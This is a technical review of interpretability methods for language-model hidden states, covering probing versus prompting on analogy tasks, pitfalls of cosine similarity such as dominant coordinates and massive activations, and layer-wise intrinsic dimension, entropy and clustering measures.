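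*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, a 2026 study of which words speakers stress, found a much smaller gap between probing and prompting, about six points. On a task with three possible answers, a linear probe on a 27B Qwen model reached 66.7%, while the best prompted commercial model reached 60.5%. A baseline that predicts each word's majority label reached 62.0%, so the probe beat it by less than five points. On a development subset, giving Qwen 500 examples in the prompt raised its accuracy from 60.5% to 63.5%, which suggests that some of the probe's advantage comes from having seen more labelled data.

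The commercial models provide the best evidence that Augustine's parallelisms can be detected without distance cues. McGovern and colleagues also shuffled the candidates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and both still reached a MAP of about 0.90, so the words contain enough information to pick out the right phrases. This makes it plausible that Llama's hidden states represent some of that information, but doesn't show that they do, since the commercial models are far more capable than a 1B Llama.

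Even their success may not depend entirely on recognising parallels. The right candidate often continues the anchor's sentence after only two or three tokens, so a model could choose the phrase that reads most naturally next. It might also remember the sermons, which are famous, and shuffling doesn't prevent either of these.

### The story scores may be at chance

For stories, probing and prompting Llama give the same MAP, about 0.35. McGovern and colleagues interpret this as weak but consistent knowledge, spread evenly over the layers. Testing that interpretation requires the chance level, which depends on the make-up of the story pools, but the paper gives this only as "X positives and Y negatives".

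When prompted, the 1B model had a pairwise accuracy of 0.494, so its ranking was close to random and its MAP of 0.349 should be close to chance for those pools. By the formula, that MAP corresponds to an average of about five positives among the 20 candidates. If the probes ranked similar pools, their best score of 0.351 is also close to chance.

The best story probe was also close to chance on a second measure, mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the rank of the first positive. The probe scored 0.462, and a random ranking with five positives in 20 scores 0.473 on average. The comparison with chance is still fragile, because the probing pools may have been different. If they had four positives in 20, chance on the first measure would be 0.31, and the probe would be a little above it.

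If chance is near 0.35, cosine similarity scores below it, at 0.324. This is partly expected, because Sourati and colleagues deliberately chose many positives for their low cosine similarity and many distractors for their surface resemblance. In their own two-way test, sentence embeddings were right only 42% of the time overall.

The learned scorers' small lead over cosine may not come from the story's moral either, but from writing style. GPT-3.5 drafted the near analogies, while crowdworkers wrote the other stories. The example that McGovern and colleagues print begins "Once upon a time, in a small village" and describes a talented presenter named Lily, while its anchor is a blunt first-person account of starting a business. If machine-drafted stories are more common among the positives, a scorer could learn to favour their style through the $h_c$ part of its input.

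The flat layer profile could therefore mean either that every layer has the same small amount of information about a story's moral, or that no layer has any that these probes can detect. Either way, it is weak evidence against the finding in *The Curious Case of Analogies* that story analogies become easier to separate in middle layers.

Vectors can capture at least some of a story's plot, despite Llama's low scores. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), by Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, systems had to decide which of two plot summaries was more like a third. The best system that compared vectors by cosine was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It first reduced each summary to a description of the course of action, then used a model trained to produce embeddings. The best system that compared the texts directly reached 78%, close to the organisers' estimate of a single human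 annotator's accuracy. These were hard cases, because the organisers kept only triples on which two language models disagreed.

### Controls that would settle it

The most useful control for phrases would be to choose negatives as close to the anchor as the positives are. For example, if the parallel phrase is two clauses after the anchor, a negative might be the clause between them. Ranking by distance alone should then score near chance, so distance would not explain a higher score from the probe. Ranking the same pools by word overlap, shared word pieces and grammatical pattern would show how much of that difference comes from the surface of the text.

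If each phrase were run through Llama on its own, without the rest of the sermon, its vector could depend only on its own words and their order. A high score would then be good evidence that the vectors capture similarities of wording or form. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the second phrase's vector may reflect the pattern only when the first phrase is in context. Repeating the original test on a Llama with random weights would help interpret a low score, since any success could come only from the tokens and the architecture.

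A scorer that sees the candidate but not the anchor would test the other shortcut. Villuri and colleagues designed data that rule it out. In their task about an ant moving on a grid, every wrong answer was the correct final position for another example, so right and wrong answers had the same distribution. A probe given only the answer scored 0.500. The equivalent for stories would be to use every story equally often as a positive and as a negative, and to keep all stories for a given proverb in the same part of the data split.

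Probing and prompting can be compared only if both tests use the same candidates and the same number of labelled examples, and neither should have access to distance. For stories, knowing the number of positives and negatives would be enough to calculate the chance level. Separate scores for far and near analogies would show whether the probe ever detects a shared moral when the surface details suggest a different match.

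The layer profile needs these controls too. If the phrase scores still peaked around layers 8 and 9 when every candidate was equally close in the text, parallel form would be easiest to detect in the middle layers. If the peak disappeared, the original profile would mostly show how closeness in the text becomes easier to detect with depth.

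## What cosine similarity between hidden states does and does not show

Researchers often use cosine similarity, the simplest of McGovern and colleagues' scorers, to judge what a layer represents. They find that the hidden states of two texts point in similar directions, and conclude that the model encodes what the texts have in common. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of width $d$,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

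Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

Cosine similarity between the hidden states of two texts can show that the model represents a property they share only if three conditions hold. The similarity must be high compared with that between unrelated texts, it must come from the part of the vectors that encodes the property, and the texts must not share anything else that could explain it, such as vocabulary. Even then, the similarity doesn't show that the model uses the property.

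### How one coordinate can decide the result

Each coordinate contributes one term to the dot product, so a large coordinate can outweigh all the others. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. Without the first coordinate they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0.

If the large coordinate is the same for every text, it does limited damage. Write the vectors as $(c, a)$ and $(c, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ hold the remaining coordinates. When $c$ is much larger than $a$ and $b$,

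$$\cos \approx 1 - \frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2c^2}$$

When hidden states share a large coordinate, every pair has a cosine close to 1. The small differences that remain rank pairs by the distance between their other coordinates instead of the angle. Centring, which subtracts the average vector from every state, removes the shared coordinate.

A large coordinate that varies between texts is worse. Suppose four texts have the vectors (100, 1, 0), (−100, 1, 0), (100, 0, 1) and (−100, 0, 1), and the last two coordinates carry the meaning. Standardising means centring each coordinate and then dividing it by its standard deviation.

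| Pair | Raw cosine | After centring | After standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning: (100, 1, 0) and (−100, 1, 0) | −0.9998 | −0.9999 | 0.33 |
| Different meaning: (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | −0.33 |

Raw cosine similarity ranks the pairs in the wrong order. Standardising each coordinate corrects the order, but centring alone does not, because the large coordinate already has a mean of zero.

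### Dominant coordinates in GPT-2, BERT and XLNet

Both problems occur in real models. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied four 12-layer models that are now mainly of historical interest. They measured anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly chosen tokens, and split it into the contributions of the 768 coordinates. They then removed the coordinates that contributed most and tested how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones still explained. These are their results for late layers of three of the models:

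| Model and layer | Average cosine of random tokens | Share from the top coordinate | Variation explained without the top coordinate | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

In GPT-2, the top coordinate accounts for most of the average similarity but not most of the differences between pairs, so it behaves much like the constant in the first example. In BERT and XLNet, a single coordinate largely determines which pairs look similar. Across all the models, one to five coordinates dominate cosine similarity in late layers, but none do in the embeddings.

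These coordinates often tracked trivial features of the input, responding strongly to full stops and to the first token. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens elsewhere.

The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were also not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured the change in the predicted word probabilities. In the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant coordinates made almost no difference. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

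Earlier work had found that cosines from the last layers barely matched human judgements of word similarity, which suggested that those layers had lost word meaning or become specialised for prediction. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the comparison on four sets of human ratings after standardising the hidden states. The match improved in nearly every layer of every model, and late layers then did at least as well as middle ones, so they had still contained the information about word meaning. Centring alone didn't correct the problem in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates varied too much.

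### Massive activations in Llama

Massive activations, the enormous values that a few tokens acquire in Llama, are a more extreme version of the problem. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found values of about 2,000 in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, roughly 10,000 times the median. They occurred in two of the 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. In the 70B model, they also occurred at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of".

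At such a token, the two coordinates almost entirely determine the cosine. With typical values of 2,557 and −1,507, they contribute about 8.8 million to the vector's squared length. If all the other coordinates had a size of 1, they would add only 4,094, or 0.05%. Sun and colleagues found in their 2026 study of the same phenomenon that the affected coordinates keep an almost fixed ratio to one another. The hidden states of any two tokens with massive activations therefore point in nearly the same direction, regardless of what the tokens mean.

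A high cosine similarity between hidden states can easily reflect a real property of the model that is unrelated to the meaning of the input. In a speech recogniser built on Llama, *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found very high cosines at layer 5 between the start token and two later tokens. All three had massive activations and tended to attract attention from other tokens. Rotating the two later states to change their alignment with the start token removed both effects.

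When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of these values to zero at layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages over 100 texts had no noticeable effect. So the model depends on the values being there, but they carry almost no information about the particular text. GPT-2 and XLNet, by contrast, barely depended on the dominant coordinates in their last layers. In both cases, a coordinate's size doesn't show how much it reveals about meaning.

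Leaving out the affected tokens doesn't fully solve the problem, because some coordinates are large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 of these outlier coordinates in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, none of which coincided with the massive activations. The 2026 paper *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* cites evidence that outlier coordinates in the last layer give frequent words a constant boost.

 

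This boost can give unrelated texts high cosine similarity in the last layer. The same paper repeats the warning that a few such coordinates can dominate the measure.

Massive activations also distort layer profiles. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep the same direction, which makes the affected states less diverse. In Llama 3 8B, they last until the feed-forward block of the final layer cancels them. A cosine profile that includes the first token can therefore jump near the start and drop at the end without any change in what the model represents about the text.

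### What counts as a high cosine

In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through three more recent models of similar size and compared the last token's hidden state across prompts. The average cosine between these unrelated texts was about 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and about 0.8 in Pythia 6.9B. It changed little across the layers they measured, which excluded the last one.

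A cosine of 0.6 would therefore be well above average in Llama and below average in Pythia. Llama's massive activations rarely occur at the last token of a prompt, so they are consistent with its low average.

Cosine similarity also depends on whether the two tokens come from the same prompt. Schulte and Rügamer note that another study, which compared tokens within the same prompt, found that cosines rose through Llama's layers. Those tokens draw on the same earlier text, so some increase is expected. A study that compares tokens within a passage therefore can't use the average cosine between tokens from separate prompts as its baseline. The same restriction applies to the cosine scores for Augustine's parallel phrases, which come from the same sermon.

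### Changing the coordinates

A more basic objection would remain even if no coordinate were unusually large. Suppose we replace every hidden state $h$ with $Ah$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. No information is lost, because multiplying by $A^{-1}$ recovers the original. A linear probe with weights $w$ also works as well as before if we replace $w$ with $A^{-\top}w$:

$$(A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Ah) = w\cdot h$$

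The best linear probe without a weight penalty therefore has exactly the same accuracy in both sets of coordinates, but cosines generally change. Take the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0, and let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new states are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), with a cosine of 0.995. A probe that read the second coordinate with a weight of 1 now needs a weight of 10, and it still gives 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. For any two states that don't lie on the same line through the origin, we can get any cosine strictly between −1 and 1 by choosing a suitable $A$.

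Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, use this kind of argument to sort common measures by which changes of coordinates leave them the same. Any invertible linear change preserves what a linear probe can read out, but only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosine similarity. Probes with a penalty on their weights are an exception, because the penalty depends on the coordinates. In the example, multiplying the weight by 10 makes the penalty 100 times larger.

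Cosine in Llama's residual stream is a property of the trained model. RMSNorm divides each state by its Euclidean length, so stretching one axis of the stream would change the lengths unevenly, and adjusting the neighbouring weights would not generally restore the output. The weights can compensate for a rotation, because it keeps all lengths the same, but a rotation also leaves cosine unchanged. Yao and colleagues show that cosine in the queries and keys inside an attention head, however, is not a property of the function the model computes, because stretching the queries can be offset in the keys.

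Two hidden states with a cosine similarity of 0.99 may still lead to very different outputs, because the next block multiplies them by weight matrices that can amplify a small component of a state and suppress a large one. Yao and colleagues add that the geometry of one trained model could be an accident of its training, so researchers should check it across several training runs before drawing general conclusions.

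*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that cosine similarity can be arbitrary in linear recommendation models, which give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest from the dot product. With one common training objective, multiplying a coordinate of the user vectors by any nonzero number and dividing the same coordinate of the item vectors by it leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the cosines between items. In one version of the model, a suitable choice of scaling makes the cosine between every pair of different items zero. A second objective, which penalises the two sets of vectors separately, gives unique cosines, but these don't necessarily match similarity in meaning.

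Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep networks but didn't test any. Their argument closely fits the last step in Llama. After the final normalisation, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, then takes dot products with the output vectors of all the words. If the output vectors are separate from the input embeddings, we could double one of those factors and halve the matching coordinate of every output vector. The predictions would stay the same, but cosines between the scaled states, which are the last entry in the Hugging Face list, would change.

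Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training rather than from cosine itself. If a model scales its vectors to length one during training, as many text search models do, its coordinates can no longer be rescaled freely. Scaling the vectors afterwards doesn't help, because training has already given the coordinates arbitrary scales. This is a good defence of cosine for search models, but it offers little support for using cosine on Llama's hidden states, which Llama learns for predicting the next word.

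### A better-founded inner product

Cosine similarity depends on the choice of inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) looked for an inner product better justified than the default. A model's next-word probabilities depend only on dot products between the final state $\lambda$ and each word's output vector $\gamma$, so training on those probabilities doesn't by itself fix the angles between output vectors or between states.

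Their principle is that concepts which can vary independently should be at right angles. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Under some further assumptions, this leads to the following inner product between differences of word vectors:

$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma'$$

where the covariance is taken over the whole vocabulary. The matching rule for final states is $\lambda^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,\lambda'$, which has a simple interpretation. The score a state gives to a word is $\lambda\cdot\gamma$, so this expression is the covariance between the scores that two states give to all the words. The corresponding cosine is the correlation between those scores. Two texts count as similar if the model ranks possible next words in much the same way after both, and no change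 of coordinates can alter that.

Park and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, such as male to female and English to French. For 26 of them, differences between matched words lined up with the concept's direction much more closely than differences between random words did. The directions for most unrelated concepts were nearly at right angles to each other.

The second result is weaker than it looks. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found the reported pattern practically everywhere, even where it should not occur. The principle also leaves one free number per dimension, which Park and colleagues set to one for convenience. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using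 Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that the method handles only binary concepts with matched pairs of single-token words.

The main limitation for layer-by-layer work is that the method covers only the final state. Park and colleagues say they don't address intermediate layers. Later blocks still have to process the state from layer 12, and its dot products with the output vectors may not reflect what those blocks will use.

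### When the corrections help

The simpler corrections work at any layer. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) has the most extensive comparison. It tested 19 similarity measures on seven datasets of sentence pairs, using 19 models that ranged from small sentence encoders to Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each measure's score was its rank correlation with the correct labels.

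One of the measures replaces each vector's values with their ranks and correlates the ranks. A coordinate with a value of 2,000 then counts only as the largest, no matter how much it exceeds the others. Parupudi divided the models by whether their most variable coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the total variance.

| | Nine models above 1% | Ten models below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine's correlation with the labels | 0.324 | 0.602 |
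| Average gain from the best other measure | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| Cosine after removing the ten main directions | 0.417 | about 0.014 lower |

The rank measure alone gained 0.053 in the first group. The variance share predicted the gain across all 19 models, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The average cosine of random pairs was a weaker predictor on a linear scale, with a correlation of 0.69 compared with 0.95 for the variance share. This fits the earlier example, in which a varying coordinate did more harm than a constant one.

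To test the explanation, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance, which eliminated 87% of the other measures' advantage in the first group. Removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. In the second group, removing the highest-variance directions made cosine slightly worse, evidently because they carried useful information. It therefore makes sense to check the variance share before applying this kind of correction.

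The study used one vector per sentence and didn't compare layers, so it can't show which layers of Llama need correcting. The corrected scores in the first group remained far below those of the second, so removing dominant directions recovers some information about meaning but doesn't make a language model's states good sentence vectors.

The cosine after centring depends on which texts supply the average vector. If the average comes from only the two texts being compared, the centred vectors are exact opposites and their cosine is always −1. For $n$ centred vectors of equal length, the average cosine between pairs is $-1/(n-1)$, whatever the texts mean. The average vector should therefore come from a large and varied set of texts, not from the few being compared.

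A high average cosine doesn't necessarily interfere with clustering. An offset shared by all states doesn't affect a method that groups them by distance, because the offset cancels when we subtract one state from another. Parupudi also cites Cai and colleagues, who found in 2021 that states that seem to crowd into a narrow cone can form separate clusters, with vectors more evenly spread inside each one. Coordinates that vary widely are still a problem, since they dominate distances as well as cosines. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions for both measures.

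### Similarity and use

Even a valid similarity score doesn't show whether the model uses what the vectors share. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) tested this in *Cosine Misleads*, using a vision-language model that produces a few intermediate vectors before it answers a question about an image. Training pushes these vectors towards a representation of the relevant part of the image, and researchers had treated high cosine similarity to that target as a sign of quality.

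Across five versions of the model, cosine similarity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94. This isn't good evidence that similarity lowers accuracy, because the correlation comes from two closely related versions. Those two had cosines of about 0.77 and an accuracy of 57%, while the other three had cosines of 0.46 to 0.56 and accuracies of 70% to 72%. Among the other three, accuracy rose slightly with cosine.

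The interventions are more convincing. Replacing the vectors with zeros, adding noise to them or swapping in vectors from another example changed accuracy by at most about four percentage points, so the model hardly relied on the vectors even though they resembled their targets.

### What a similarity claim should report

A study needs a comparison group at every layer to guard against false positives. A claim that a layer represents a story's moral, for example, needs evidence that pairs of stories with the same moral have higher cosines than pairs with different morals. The two groups should match in vocabulary, length, format and token position. The AUROC for telling the groups apart is more useful than the difference between their averages, because a constant coordinate can compress all the scores without changing their order, which shrinks the difference but leaves the AUROC unchanged.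 Without a comparison group, average cosines can't be compared across layers or between Llama and Pythia.

The study should also report which tokens it used, whether they included the first token and punctuation, and how it pooled them. It should give the share of variance in the largest coordinate, results for both raw and standardised states, and the source of the averages used to standardise them. If a similarity peak in the middle layers disappears after standardising, it probably came from a few coordinates. If the peak remains, shared wording could still explain it, so the study also needs a text-only baseline on the same pairs.

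Two states can have a low cosine and still share information that a probe finds easily. Suppose a property accounts for 1% of each state's squared length and the rest of the two states is unrelated. Two texts that share the property will have a cosine of about 0.01, and two with opposite values about −0.01. Both are smaller in magnitude than the 0.016 typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions. With enough labelled examples, a linear probe could still learn the direction and classify the texts accurately. Researchers who find no difference in cosine should therefore train a probe at the same layer before concluding that the property is absent.

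## Dimension, entropy and clustering across layers

Cosine similarity compares two hidden states at a time, but researchers also study all the states that a layer produces for many texts or tokens, without using labels. They estimate how many dimensions the states fill, how evenly the states spread across directions, and whether they form clusters. In Llama-style models these measures often change sharply around the middle layers, which several papers interpret as a shift to more abstract information. But the results seem inconsistent, since the estimated dimension peaks at mid-depth in one well-known study, while entropy, a measure of spread, drops there in another.

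### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates it takes to describe the set locally. Points along a coiled wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if the wire sits in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

Estimates rely on how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. If points lie evenly in $d$ dimensions, the number within a radius $r$ of any point grows as $r^d$. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Then

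$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d}$$

On a line, half of all points have a second neighbour at least twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, fewer than one in 1,000 do. The TwoNN estimator works backwards from the observed ratios:

$$\hat{d} = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{r_2(i)}{r_1(i)}\right]^{-1}$$

If the second neighbour is always 10% farther away than the first, the logarithm is 0.095 and the estimate is 10.5.

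The closest neighbours may reflect little more than noise. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, therefore used a generalised version called GRIDE, which compares the distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours. If $\mu$ is the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller, then $u = \mu^{-d}$ lies between 0 and 1 and has the probability density

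$$g(u) = \frac{\big[u\,(1-u)\big]^{k-1}}{B(k,k)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The estimate is the value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely. With $k=1$ every value of $u$ is equally likely, which is the TwoNN model. Cheng and colleagues varied $k$ and chose a value in a range where the estimate was stable.

The study covered five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B. Each estimate of dimension used the last token's state from 10,000 passages of 20 words. Although the states have 4,096 coordinates, the estimated dimension was only in the tens. It was high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 in four of the models, and from layer 17 to layer 23 in OPT. When the words of the corpora were shuffled, the dimension stayed low at every layer. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia, whose developers publish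 versions saved during training, the peak grew as training went on.

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduces the mid-layer peak in intrinsic dimension using the TwoNN estimator on 100-word passages, and also finds a second peak near the end of some models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak intrinsic dimensions of about 19 to 22 in six models whose hidden states have 768 to 2,048 coordinates.

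To find out what the peak meant, Cheng and colleagues trained small neural-network probes at every layer. Accuracy at recovering a sentence's length began to fall sharply around the start of the peak. They also trained probes to detect scrambled word order, a word that made no sense in context, and clauses in an implausible order. On these three harder tasks, accuracy reached or approached its maximum within the peak and then changed little. The accuracy of linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments also levelled off within the peak.

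For Llama this is a loose match, because a peak that covers over a third of the layers could easily contain the point where a probe levels off. OPT is better evidence because its peak comes about ten layers later and its probes also level off later. Across models, an earlier peak was associated with better next-word prediction (the rank correlation between the start of the peak and the average prediction error was 0.65). But the 15 data points come from only five models, each tested on three collections of text, so the reported p-value of 0.01 overstates the strength of the evidence.

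### What makes the estimate rise

Schulte and Rügamer argue that these estimates can't be tracking intrinsic dimension, because the true dimension can fall from layer to layer but never rise. Their proof relies on the layers of a neural network being Lipschitz maps, at least for inputs of limited size, which means they stretch the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor. Such a map can fold or flatten a surface, but it can't turn a curve into a surface. A constant bias in the estimator wouldn't explain why the estimates rise.

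This proof doesn't apply when researchers measure only the last token's state, because the layer acts on all the tokens' states together and attention can add information from earlier tokens. For example, if the first of two tokens has a state that varies along one coordinate and the last token's state varies along another, the last token's state starts with one dimension but can have two after attention copies the first token's coordinate into it. The data-processing inequality doesn't apply to the last token's state alone for the same reason.

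Schulte and Rügamer's second argument covers this case. The possible texts form a countable set, so the hidden states do too, and any countable set of points has a true dimension of zero. The peak therefore can't be a peak in true dimension, but the estimate could still describe how the states look at a certain scale, just as a printed photograph consists of separate dots but looks continuous from a normal distance. Cheng and colleagues do say that the estimate depends on scale.

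In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, Schulte and Rügamer found that the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers. Adding the same amount to both distances raises the TwoNN estimate of dimension. If every point has neighbours at distances 1 and 2, the estimate is 1.4, and if a layer adds 8 to both distances, it rises to 9.5. Doubling both distances would leave it at 1.4, so the growing length of the residual stream can't explain the rise by itself. The layers must also bring the ratio between the distances closer to 1. Adding context that differs between every pair of texts would do this, but so would adding random noise.

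Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the states' variance is spread over directions, which is easier to measure with entropy. But *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), which compares language models with brain activity, still cites peaks in dimension as the onset of abstract linguistic information.

### Entropy within a text

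To calculate matrix-based entropy, we put the hidden states into a matrix $Z$ with one state per row. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$ give the total squared length of the states along each of their main directions. Dividing by the sum turns them into shares, and the entropy is

$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Four vectors of length 1 at right angles have four equal shares and an entropy of 2 bits. If all four point the same way, the entropy is 0. If they are at right angles but one has length 100, that vector's share is 10,000/10,003 and the entropy is only 0.004 bits, although the other three are as different from one another as before.

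In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) applied this measure in two ways. Prompt entropy uses all the token states from one text, while dataset entropy uses one averaged state from each of many texts. They also tested every layer of several models on 32 text-embedding tasks, including classification, clustering and judging sentence similarity. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%. The smaller gains are weaker evidence, because the best of many layers will usually do slightly better than a layer chosen in advance.

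Prompt entropy dropped markedly in the middle layers of Pythia, more so in larger versions, while BERT's stayed high. Among five image models, only the one that predicts the next patch of an image had a similar drop. Skean and colleagues concluded that training models to predict the next element makes them compress information in the middle layers and then expand it again. Mamba fits this less well, because it also learns by predicting the next token, though without attention, and its entropy profile was much flatter.

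Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the drop to the massive activations at the first token. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's state and $R$ the combined squared length of all the others. Let $\alpha$ measure how closely the others line up with the first, from 0 for right angles to 1 for the same line. They proved that the largest share satisfies

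$$p_1 \ge \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}, \qquad c = \frac{M}{R}$$

When $c$ is very large, this share must be close to 1 and the entropy close to 0, whatever the other tokens contain. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the resulting limit on entropy almost exactly matched the measured values.

They also tested the explanation by removing the source of the massive activation in Llama 3 8B, which is the first layer's feed-forward output at the first token. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations build up over several layers, and the drop disappeared only when they removed all of these layers' contributions. The explanation also fits Skean and colleagues' finding that the drop is large in the residual stream but mild in the output of each block.

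Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models mix information in their early layers, compress it in the middle ones and refine it in the last. In support, they report that embedding tasks and linear probes do best at 25% to 75% of the depth, while next-word prediction keeps improving to the end. But a first token with a huge vector lowers the entropy without making the other tokens any more alike, as in the example of the four vectors. The researchers measured how their interventions affected entropy, attention and vector length, so the results don't show that the massive activations help with embedding tasks. In Llama 3 8B, almost every layer has the huge first-token vector, so entropy falls before the model can have done much to combine the words. This makes the drop a poor marker of abstraction.

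### How dimension can peak while entropy drops

The two results come from different sets of vectors:

| Study | Vectors in the cloud | Measure | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Last token of 10,000 texts | Dimension, from local distances | Peak |
| Skean and colleagues | All tokens of one text | Entropy, from all directions | Drop |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | All tokens of one text, including the first | Entropy, from all directions | Drop |
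| Schulte and Rügamer | Last token of 10,000 texts | Entropy, after subtracting the average state | Rise, then fall |

The last row shows that the measures disagree mainly because some compare states across texts and others compare states within one text, not because some are local and others global. When Schulte and Rügamer calculated entropy across texts, it rose and fell much as the estimated dimension did. The last-token states of different texts spread out and then draw together again, whereas within a single text one very large state dominates the rest.

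The same layer can look extremely compressed when entropy is measured within each text and as varied as possible when it is measured across texts. Suppose three texts all start with a token whose state is (100, 0, 0, 0), and end with tokens whose states are (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Each text's two states have an entropy of about 0.001 bits. Across the texts, the three last states have an entropy of 1 bit after we subtract their average, the most that three centred vectors can have.

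Subtracting the average also matters, because a large offset shared by every state keeps entropy low however much the texts differ. Dimension estimates use only distances between states, so the offset doesn't affect them.

Pooling may explain another disagreement. Cheng and colleagues note that an earlier study of transformers linked semantic information to a dip in dimension between two peaks, not to the first peak. That study averaged over tokens and classified each example by its nearest neighbours, whereas Cheng and colleagues used last tokens and trained probes. The earlier study also included only one language model.

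### Clusters of subjects and answers

A cloud can have the same overall spread whether it is smooth or broken into groups. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, looked for groups with density-peaks clustering, which doesn't require researchers to choose the number of clusters. It first estimates the dimension $d$ with GRIDE. It then estimates the density around each point from the distance $r_i$ to its $k$-th neighbour:

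$$\rho_i = \frac{k}{N\,\omega_d\, r_i^{\,d}}$$

where $N$ is the number of points and $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. Points where the density is highest become peaks, and the algorithm assigns the points around them to those peaks. Finally, it compares each peak with the saddle, the highest pass that leads to a neighbouring peak, and merges the two if the difference could be due to chance.

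Suppose a peak has a log density of 2.5, the saddle has 2.4, and the standard error of the difference is 0.2. The peak is only 0.5 standard errors above the saddle, less than the 1.6 that Doimo and colleagues required, so the clusters merge. If the saddle were at 1.5, the difference would be five standard errors and the clusters would stay separate.

Critiques of dimension estimates also apply to the clustering. The difference in log density between two points is the estimated dimension $d$ times the difference in the logarithms of their neighbour distances, so doubling $d$ doubles the height of every peak above its saddle. This doesn't change which points are densest, but it can change which clusters merge. Doimo and colleagues repeated the analysis with much looser and stricter thresholds, and the clusters for prompts with five examples were fairly stable.

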